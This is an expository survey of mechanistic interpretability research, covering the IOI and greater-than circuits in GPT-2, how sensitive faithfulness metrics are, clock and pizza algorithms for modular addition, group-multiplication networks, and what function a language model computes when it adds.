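| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit alone | New circuit alone |
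|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

A difference of 2.12 gives "Mary" about 89% of the two names' combined probability, and a difference of 1.23 gives it about 77%. So on average the model favors the right name on prompts where the three-step procedure gives no answer. A rule of avoiding the subject of the last clause would explain why the model favors the right name, but not why the difference shrinks with every extra "Mary". The model also does better on these prompts when the right name comes first, which neither rule predicts. It seems to combine several cues, including repetition, instead of removing repeated names outright.

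The original circuit did better than the full model on both variants, with a logit difference 2.6 times as large when "Mary" occurred three times. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers test a circuit. The original circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the duplicate token heads, but none from a second "Mary", because the original prompts didn't have one. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, they removed the information that "Mary" was also repeated. The heads could respond only to the repetition of "John", so the circuit always suppressed "John", the wrong answer. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

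They then searched for new circuits on the changed prompts and found the same 26 heads. The original circuit has 110 connections, and the new ones add 10 for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. The new circuits' logit difference is somewhat below the full model's instead of above it. One previous token head attends mostly to whichever name came first, which may explain the effect of order. The study does not establish how the model selects one of the two repeated names.

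Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is true of its components, which keep much the same attention patterns on the new prompts, but not of the algorithm, because the same heads produce an answer where the three-step procedure can't. Finding the same heads at work on new prompts therefore supports a claim about where the computation happens and which heads contribute to it, but doesn't show that the original description of the function was correct.

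### Many of the same heads in a different task

If the circuit isn't specific to indirect objects, it might also take part in tasks that have none. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with the Colored Objects task. Each prompt lists three things, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the colour of one of them. A solved example comes first to show that the answer should be a colour. GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, so they used GPT-2 medium, after checking that it had a similar IOI circuit.

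For each task, the researchers selected the 2% of heads with the largest effects under path patching. Of the 32 heads they compared, 25 (78%) were shared. In both tasks, duplicate token and induction heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads at the end copy an earlier word into the answer. But in indirect object identification (IOI) the model should avoid the repeated name, whereas in Colored Objects the repeated word "pencil" points to the colour it should copy. In place of the inhibition heads used in IOI, three other heads pass on which object the question is about. When the researchers blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to the one in three expected from guessing among the listed colours.

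The model's normal accuracy was 49.6%. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over both right and wrong colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Part of this rise is unsurprising, because the researchers used the correct answers to direct the heads, and the negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Changing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads, which is a better test of the circuit, raised it to 81.5%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

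These results suggest that the label "name mover" came from the original prompts, in which every possible answer was a name. Merullo and colleagues propose a broader description, in which part of the circuit selects and copies one item from a list of options. This description fits both tasks better, but two tasks can't show how widely it applies. Both tasks also end by copying an earlier word, so some of the overlap may come from the form of the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its comparison of two tasks with yes/no answers, and warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

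### A circuit for "greater than"

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) takes the name of the function from mathematics. The researchers gave GPT-2 short, unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 32. They paired start years from the 12th to the 18th century with 120 nouns that can have a duration. The last two digits of the start year ran from 02 to 98, so every prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer.

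Their main measure, the probability difference, is the total probability of all two-digit years after the start year minus the total for the rest. If YY stands for the start year's last two digits and p(y) for the probability of answer y:

probability difference = sum of p(y) for y > YY − sum of p(y) for y ≤ YY

A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score on the probability difference without using the start year. A second measure, cutoff sharpness, therefore tests whether the model's answer depends on that year. It is p(YY+1) − p(YY−1), where YY is the start year's last two digits. GPT-2 averaged 81.7% on the probability difference and 6.0% on cutoff sharpness.

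Even these two measures don't show that the model computes "greater than". A model that always added one to the start year, answering 33 in the example, would score 100% on both. The full distribution of answers, which Hanna and colleagues also plotted, rules this out for GPT-2. GPT-2 spreads its probability over many later years, but the probabilities drop 15 to 20 years after the start, perhaps because the model has learned how long wars and dynasties tend to last. "A plausible end year" would describe this output at least as well as "a greater number". The probability difference doesn't distinguish between these descriptions because it treats all later years alike.

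The researchers found the circuit by replacing the start year's last two digits with 01, so that a component that normally favours years after 32 would favour years after 01. The circuit contains seven attention heads, which bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs of the last four layers, which raise the scores of later years. When only the circuit received the real start year, the probability difference was 72.7%, nearly 90% of the original. When only the rest of the model received it, the difference was −36.6%.

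To see whether this was a general circuit for "greater than", they tried other prompts in the same format.

| Prompt | Numbers GPT-2 favoured | Components involved |
|---|---|---|
| A war started in 1732 and ended in 17… | Above 32 | The year circuit, which recovered 98.8% of performance |
| A price ranges from $1732 to $17… | Above 32 | The year circuit, 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17… | Above 32 | The year circuit, 67.8%; with one more MLP and two more heads, 90.3% |
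| 1732 is smaller than 17… | 32 itself | A different set of heads and MLPs |
| A war ended in 1732 and started in 17… | Above 32, wrongly | The year circuit |
| A war lasted from 732 BC to 7… | Above 32, wrongly | The year circuit |

The results for prices and the number sequence suggest that the function isn't limited to years. The prompt with "smaller than" shows that GPT-2 doesn't always use the circuit when it would help. In the last two cases, the model uses the circuit even though the correct answer is a smaller number. These errors are evidence against the claim that GPT-2 understands dates or has a general grasp of order. They are weaker evidence against "greater than" as the circuit's function, because the circuit does the same thing with 32 in the BC prompt as in the original one. In Marr's terms, the account of what the circuit computes still holds for these prompts, but the account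 of why that function suits the task does not.

It is also unclear which algorithm the model uses. Hanna and colleagues point out that the MLPs could compare numbers, or they could have stored which years come after each start year. The final two digits can take only 97 values, and both methods would compute the same function over them. The model's internal representations of the years lie in numerical order, which seems to suggest that it compares numbers. But removing the dimensions that carried this order made little difference, and removing all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs reduced the probability difference only to 64.7%.

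### How the circuit depends on the prompts

The names of all three circuits are accurate only if the model processes all the prompts in a task the same way. The usual search can't test this because it averages each connection's effect over all the prompts and returns one circuit.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the assumption is false by mixing addition with a task that asked which object was in a particular box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the model with the whole circuit disabled. The box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, as good as or better than the separate circuits on their own tasks.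 Almost all its connections were also in at least one of those circuits. A researcher who treated the mixture as one task could not have detected the mistake from the mixed circuit's faithfulness.

To test whether something similar happens within ordinary tasks, they then wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with two or three people, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant was also faithful on another. Across three models, they tested 136 pairs of variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. None of the seven IOI pairs tested in GPT-2 small transferred both ways. A one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism contains the other or that the two merely overlap. The results still make it risky to refer to "the" IOI circuit without saying which prompts were used to find it.

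Small changes to a prompt can change which circuit a model uses or stop a circuit from working. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates for the same task trigger different circuits. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a circuit for making verbs agree with their subjects worked with new nouns and verbs, but not when an adverb came between the noun and the verb. This suggests that some of its components make predictions only directly after a noun phrase, a restriction that the label "subject-verb agreement" doesn't convey.

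Even without new templates, a search can give different results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual IOI sentences and found that it varied widely between sentences. Circuits for IOI, agreement and "greater than" also changed when they resampled the prompts or altered the search settings. They recommend repeating a search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits differ.

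However, different circuits can compute the same function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but they largely worked on one another's inputs, and internal states from one group of tokens could replace those from another. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Similarly, Rai and colleagues found that circuits for completing repeated sequences transferred in both directions in all nine pairs tested. Copying may be a more uniform task for these models than IOI. Either way, testing a circuit on other prompts gives better evidence about its function than counting the connections it shares with another circuit.

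Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by the connections that matter for each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. Researchers then don't have to assume a single mechanism, but they still choose which prompts to group.

### How the score depends on the measure

The 87% faithfulness of the IOI circuit also depends on how one calculates it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. The scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on whether they replaced whole components or single connections, which values they inserted, and at which tokens. The test that best matches the original hypothesis replaced connections at the positions named in the original account. Its median score was well over 100%, which means the isolated circuit separated the names more strongly than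 the full model did.

A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also found substantially higher scores with the second method in real data. Results varied so much between prompts that the average could be good even though the circuit and the model disagreed on many of them.

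The logit difference compares only two names, so it leaves out every other word the model might produce. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI as 79.7%. The gap between 99.3% and 79.7% may come partly from how answers were scored, because a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank another word first.

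Average agreement also reveals little about whether a circuit explains a model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), the model made 640 errors on 60,000 IOI prompts, or about 1%. A circuit that never erred would agree with the model on almost 99% of the prompts but explain none of its errors. The study therefore measures agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. This helps test a claimed function because competing descriptions often give the same answers wherever the model succeeds.

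What a circuit is supposed to do depends partly on how researchers test it. If they replace activations with averages from the three-name sentences, the model still receives the information that a name should come next, and the circuit only has to choose the name. If they set the activations to zero, that information is lost, and the circuit has to supply it too. Miller and colleagues write that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology," and they don't regard either test as the correct one in general.

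## When the function is known in advance, does the circuit reveal the algorithm?

Researchers who study GPT-2 have to infer what a circuit computes from a limited set of prompts. They can avoid this by choosing a function first and training a small network on it until it makes almost no mistakes. If the function has few enough inputs, they can check every one. Any remaining disagreement is then mostly about which algorithm the network uses to compute the function.

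### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is the best-studied function of this kind. To add two numbers from 0 to 11 modulo 12, we add them as usual and subtract 12 if the result is 12 or more. So 10 + 3 gives 1, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Each number from 0 to 112 was a separate token, and nothing about the tokens showed that 5 comes after 4. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right too.

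According to Nanda and colleagues, it does this by turning numbers into angles. Let P be the modulus, k a whole number, and w = 2πk/P. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Place a and b on a circle by computing cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Multiply these values together to get the position of the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

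3. Give each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score. The algorithm doesn't need a separate step to subtract P, because going past a full turn has the same effect.

For 10 + 3 modulo 12 with k = 1, each unit is 30°, so the two angles are 300° and 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is the position of 1.

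The frequency k is how many times the numbers go round the circle before they repeat. With k = 1, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as high as the answer itself. Adding the scores from a second frequency, here k = 5, widens the gap.

| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
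| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

With a single frequency modulo 113, the right answer would score only about 0.0015 higher than the next-best answers. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose scores add up at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

### Evidence from weights, ablations and training

Nanda and colleagues first applied the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the network's weights. Of the 56 frequencies possible with this modulus, only six were prominent in the lists of numbers that the network looks up for its input tokens, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five. The weights that turn MLP activations into scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)),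 the values that the second step of the algorithm should produce, explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP activations.

The ablations supported the same account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores significantly increased the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Removing all the other frequencies, which left only the proposed algorithm, cut the loss by 70%. When the researchers removed the algorithm's ten directions from the MLP activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that assigns equal probability to all 113 answers.

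Training provided a different kind of evidence. The network memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, but did badly on new pairs until much later, when its accuracy on them rose suddenly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training pairs without them. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, performance with only the frequencies started to improve and performance without them got worse, although the ordinary loss hardly changed. The network was already building the circuit while it still relied partly on memorised answers. It then lost those answers, helped by weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. The five frequencies came from the finished network, so they couldn't have been used to predict these changes, but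 the gradual changes fit the claim that the frequencies form one mechanism.

The evidence is weaker for how the network multiplies sines and cosines. Its MLP neurons use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so no neuron multiplies two inputs exactly. Nanda and colleagues found that products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those neurons' activations with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3%. These results show roughly what the neurons output, but not how they compute it. Later disputes have largely been about this middle step.

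### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They called the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found the "clock", and reported that some of their networks used another one, which they called the "pizza". Both place the numbers on a circle, but the pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles:

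midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. These lines divide the disc into slices, and the network has to find out which slice the midpoint is in. It can do so by doubling the midpoint's angle, which turns opposite directions into the same one. ReLU neurons can do this approximately, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The algorithm therefore needs absolute values where the clock needs products. The scores also differ:

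clock score = cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

For 10 + 3 modulo 12, the two points are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), so the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07). Its angle is 15°, and doubling that gives 30°, the position of 1. But the midpoint is close to the centre, so the right answer scores only 0.26. The sum 6 + 7 has the same answer but scores 0.97, because 6 and 7 are neighbours. For 10 + 4, the points are opposite each other, so the midpoint is the centre and every answer scores 0.

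With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some come close. Using several circles helps, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how an answer's score changes when the first number's embedding is altered slightly with how it changes when the second's is. In the pizza algorithm, the score depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the effects are the same. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the effects generally differ. Distance irrelevance is the average standard deviation of the right answer's score among pairs of numbers the same distance apart,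 divided by its standard deviation over all pairs. A low value suggests the pizza algorithm, in which this score depends on distance.

| Measurement | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues also compared both formulas with the pizza network's scores, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, but the clock formula still explained about 75%. A formula can therefore fit the scores fairly well even when the network uses a different algorithm.

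Which algorithm a network learns depends largely on its attention heads. A normal head calculates its attention weights from the input, which lets it multiply information about one number by information about the other. In the pizza network, the researchers had fixed these weights, so the heads could only add. They then trained networks between the two extremes by mixing the normal attention pattern M with a constant one, J:

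M′ = αM + (1−α)J

Networks with a low attention rate (α) mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those with a high one mostly learned the clock. The switch was sharp, and wider networks switched at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but improves attention less.

Some networks may use both well-understood algorithms on different circles, and many seem to use neither, even though modular addition is a simple function. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained placed their numbers on circles, and only 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers did. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the rest may have come close, but others placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

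### Two accounts of shuffling

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, an element that changes nothing, and a way to undo each element. The rule must also give the same result however one brackets a longer combination. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another group, called S5. Combining two shuffles means doing one after the other, and the order matters.

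*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed an algorithm for combining two elements of any finite group. It uses group representations, which are a different concept from the internal representations discussed elsewhere in interpretability. A group representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. According to the paper, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c and the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

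For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the score in the earlier trigonometric algorithm. Each frequency corresponds to a different representation of the group. Chughtai and colleagues could therefore treat the trigonometric algorithm as a special case of their own.

In a network trained on S5, the group of all shuffles of five objects, two group representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. One records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other, called the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. Keeping only the part of the scores that these two explained reduced the loss by 70%. Networks trained from different random starting points often used different representations, so the researchers concluded that the general method was universal but the particular circuits were not.

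Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion. The 24 shuffles that leave the fifth card in place form a smaller group, called a subgroup. Following each of them with the same further shuffle gives a coset, a set of 24 shuffles that all move the fifth card to the same place. Stander and colleagues found that most neurons receive the same input for every shuffle in a coset.

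One example is a neuron that helps detect whether the card in fifth place ends up in first place. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to place j, and the second moves whatever is in place i to first place. The card ends up in first place exactly when i = j.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the first shuffle, if j is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Input from the second shuffle, if i is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

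The two inputs add up to zero only when i = j. If j is 4 and i is 2, the total is 4, so the neuron responds and the network can rule out that the fifth card came first. If j is 2 and i is 4, the total is −4, which ReLU turns into zero. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers that case. Together, the 25 combinations of starting and final places are enough to identify any shuffle.

### Reconciling the two accounts

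Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks on S5 and found that in all of them, each neuron used a single group representation and was concentrated on cosets, so both earlier observations were correct. But they argue that neither account fully describes the algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues do not explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. The coset account requires certain inputs to cancel, but many settings of the weights would meet this requirement, including some that give wrong answers.

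Wu and colleagues found a more specific structure, which is easier to picture with fewer cards. Match three cards to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and every shuffle is a rotation or reflection of the triangle. Four cards correspond to the corners of a tetrahedron, and five to five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The network uses such a set of points, with one neuron, or several acting together, for each ordered pair of points. The standard representation of S5 therefore requires at least 25 neurons.

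For the weights from one input to one neuron alone, this description is equivalent to the two earlier properties combined. But it also describes how a neuron's input and output weights are related and how the neurons fit together. The description also explains why, as Chughtai and colleagues found, networks learn the standard representation much more often than a variant of it, even though both use 4 × 4 matrices. The variant needs at least ten points, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25.

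### Testing an explanation with a proof

Stander and colleagues supported their coset account with causal interventions. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network where they knew that account was false, and the results still favored it. The interventions could have counted against the coset account, but favorable results supported it only weakly.

They therefore used a different test, the compact proof, which *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had developed on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. It works in four steps:

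1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Work out by how much the right answer leads the others in the idealised network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the limit.

If the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network, and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also get the answer right. If it could reduce the lead by up to 6, the program can't guarantee the right answer, although the real network may still give it. A false explanation can't inflate the result, because the program compares the idealised network with the real weights.

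The proof is only useful if it takes less work than checking all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The symmetry in Wu and colleagues' explanation makes the lead in the idealised network the same for every pair, so one check is enough.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Explanation by Wu and colleagues | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
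| Coset explanation | 0% | – |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many of these networks did not fit their explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The failed proofs showed them gaps in their understanding, even though every network had the two properties from the earlier accounts.

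*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues for compact proofs because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Running the network on every input measures its accuracy exactly but requires no understanding of how it works. A vague explanation may be simple, but it leaves too much unspecified to prove anything about the network's accuracy.

The 0% for cosets does not refute that explanation, because turning an informal account into a program means filling its gaps with worst-case assumptions, and Wu and colleagues say that theirs may have been too pessimistic. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence. It shows that the real network is close enough to the idealised one for the explanation to account for its answers, whereas a faithfulness score is usually an average over selected prompts. Another explanation might still do as well. The method is hard to scale because small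 deviations from the idealised network accumulate, which *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies as a key obstacle even in one-layer transformers.

### One algorithm for modular addition?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single algorithm. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after the classical theorem by which one can, for example, find a sum modulo 12 from its remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4. For 10 + 3, both remainders are 1. The first leaves 1, 4, 7 and 10 as possible answers, and the second leaves 1, 5 and 9. These lists are also cosets, and the answer is 1, the only number on both.

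This method requires a modulus with suitable factors, and a prime such as 59 or 113 has none. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version. A neuron with frequency 11 and modulus 66 responds identically to all multiples of 6. With modulus 67, the same frequency gives a response of 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.89 at 30. The multiples of 6 no longer form a coset, but the neuron still responds similarly to nearby ones. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset.

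In their algorithm, neurons at several frequencies each raise the scores of the answers in an approximate coset that contains the right answer. Wrong answers may belong to some of these sets, but the right answer belongs to all of them. They prove that, if the neurons' activations are simple waves, the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to score well above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

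They tested this on networks with one to four layers, including transformers with the clock and pizza architectures. The number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. With modulus 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets, as expected if they were approximating the classical method. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron's ReLU was close to the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves generally preserved accuracy, although deeper transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

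As *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) summarizes Zhong and colleagues' definitions, the attention heads of a clock network combine the two angles before the MLP receives them. The first MLP layer should then receive waves in a+b, but McCracken and colleagues found separate waves in a and b in that layer, even in the clock architecture. This suggests that the MLP does more of the combining than the simple picture of a clock implies.

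McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits can differ greatly in detail. They compare the circuits to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store the links differently. Their disagreement with Zhong and colleagues is therefore partly about what to call an algorithm. The shared description makes predictions about frequencies that could have failed, but it leaves open how a network combines a and b, which is what the names "clock" and "pizza" were meant to distinguish.

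They also conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. For permutation groups they rely on Stander and colleagues, and they do not address the objection from Wu and colleagues that cosets alone do not fully describe the algorithm. They acknowledge that they did not study groups more complex than cyclic groups but simpler than permutation groups.

Papers from 2026 still use the older names, clock and pizza. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes the two as distinct solutions, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) builds a multilingual version of the task on the assumption that the original network uses the clock. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports related wave patterns in a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which uses them for addition in base 10.

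### When do two algorithms count as one?

Whether a clock network and a pizza network run the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes.

| What the description includes | Clock | Pizza | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer with the highest score | a + b modulo P | a + b modulo P | Yes |
| Approximate cosets at several frequencies | Present | Present | Yes |
| The formula for the score | cos(w(a+b−c)) | The same, times a factor that depends on a−b | No |
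| The operation that combines a and b | Adds angles by multiplying | Takes a midpoint, then absolute values | No |

The researchers chose which answer should score highest but not the scores of all the answers, so they fixed the function only at one level of detail. The clock and the pizza give the same top answer but assign different scores, so they compute the same function only if we ignore the scores. This is why distance irrelevance can distinguish them from their outputs alone. Zhong and colleagues' main test for a pizza is therefore a pattern in the output, and they explicitly treat that pattern, rather than the exact circuit, as the defining feature.

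*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Sun and Toneva, offers a general criterion under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They argue that equivalence only makes sense relative to a chosen level of abstraction, and that defining it without one leads to absurd results. They also test a practical measure of equivalence, which compares the internal states of many networks that implement each interpretation.

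For the test, they wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They converted each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it. The measure is close to 1 when two sets of networks are indistinguishable. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Two ways of sorting therefore appear more alike than sorting and counting, but the measure has no threshold above which two programs count as the same algorithm. The researchers also had a list of the programs in advance, which nobody has for a trained network.

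The choice of coordinates can also make one algorithm look like two. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies, whereas those trained on addition used only a few. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) attributes the difference to how those researchers ordered the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so each number from 1 to 6 can be replaced by its exponent. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5. The fifth power is 5, which equals 12 modulo 7. When Nguyen arranged the numbers by exponent, the network seemed to use only a few frequencies, much as in addition. The researchers had fixed the labels of the inputs and outputs, but they still had to find an ordering that made sense of the steps between them.

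Fixing the function rules out many descriptions of the algorithm, because every serious candidate has to give the right answer for all pairs, and researchers can build and test each one in full. The choice among the remaining descriptions depends on what researchers want to predict. The shared account by McCracken and colleagues is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus. To predict which sums will fail if all but one of the circles are removed, researchers need to know whether the network is a clock or a pizza, because only a pizza does poorly on numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

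## What function does a language model compute when it adds?

Researchers can run a small network for modular addition on every possible input. They can't do this for addition in a language model, because there is no largest sum, and any finite set of correct answers also fits infinitely many functions other than addition. The philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated this problem in 1982 with an invented function called "quus". If both numbers are below 57, quus gives their sum, and otherwise it gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both addition and quus. For 68 + 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. An answer of 125 would therefore rule out quus, but not a similar function that starts to differ from addition at a million.

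Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three language models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The most accurate, Llama3.1-8B, got 98.0% right, but this doesn't show how it would answer 400 + 300. In GPT-J, the activations for numbers change abruptly at 100 along the direction in which they vary most. This suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently, so a function that departs from addition at 100 is a more realistic alternative to addition than quus.

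Evidence from inside a model can make some rivals to addition less plausible. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a formula to GPT-J's activations for 80% of the numbers they tested, and it also worked for the other 20%. If one formula fits 56, 57 and 58, a change of rule at 57 would have to come from somewhere else in the network. But this evidence covers only the numbers they tested.

### When is an answer a mistake?

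GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right. If the function a model computes is just its pairing of inputs with outputs, GPT-J computes a function that agrees with addition on about 8,050 input pairs and differs on the other 1,950, not addition itself. On this definition it never makes a mistake, because whatever it returns is the correct value of that function. To say that it adds but sometimes makes mistakes, we need a standard that its answers can fail to meet.

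Kripke raised the same difficulty about people. A person's dispositions don't establish that they mean addition, because people are disposed to make errors as well as to give correct sums. A machine's behavior doesn't determine which function it computes either, because the machine can break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what its designer intended. We can't appeal to a designer's intention for GPT-J, because nobody designed its method of adding.

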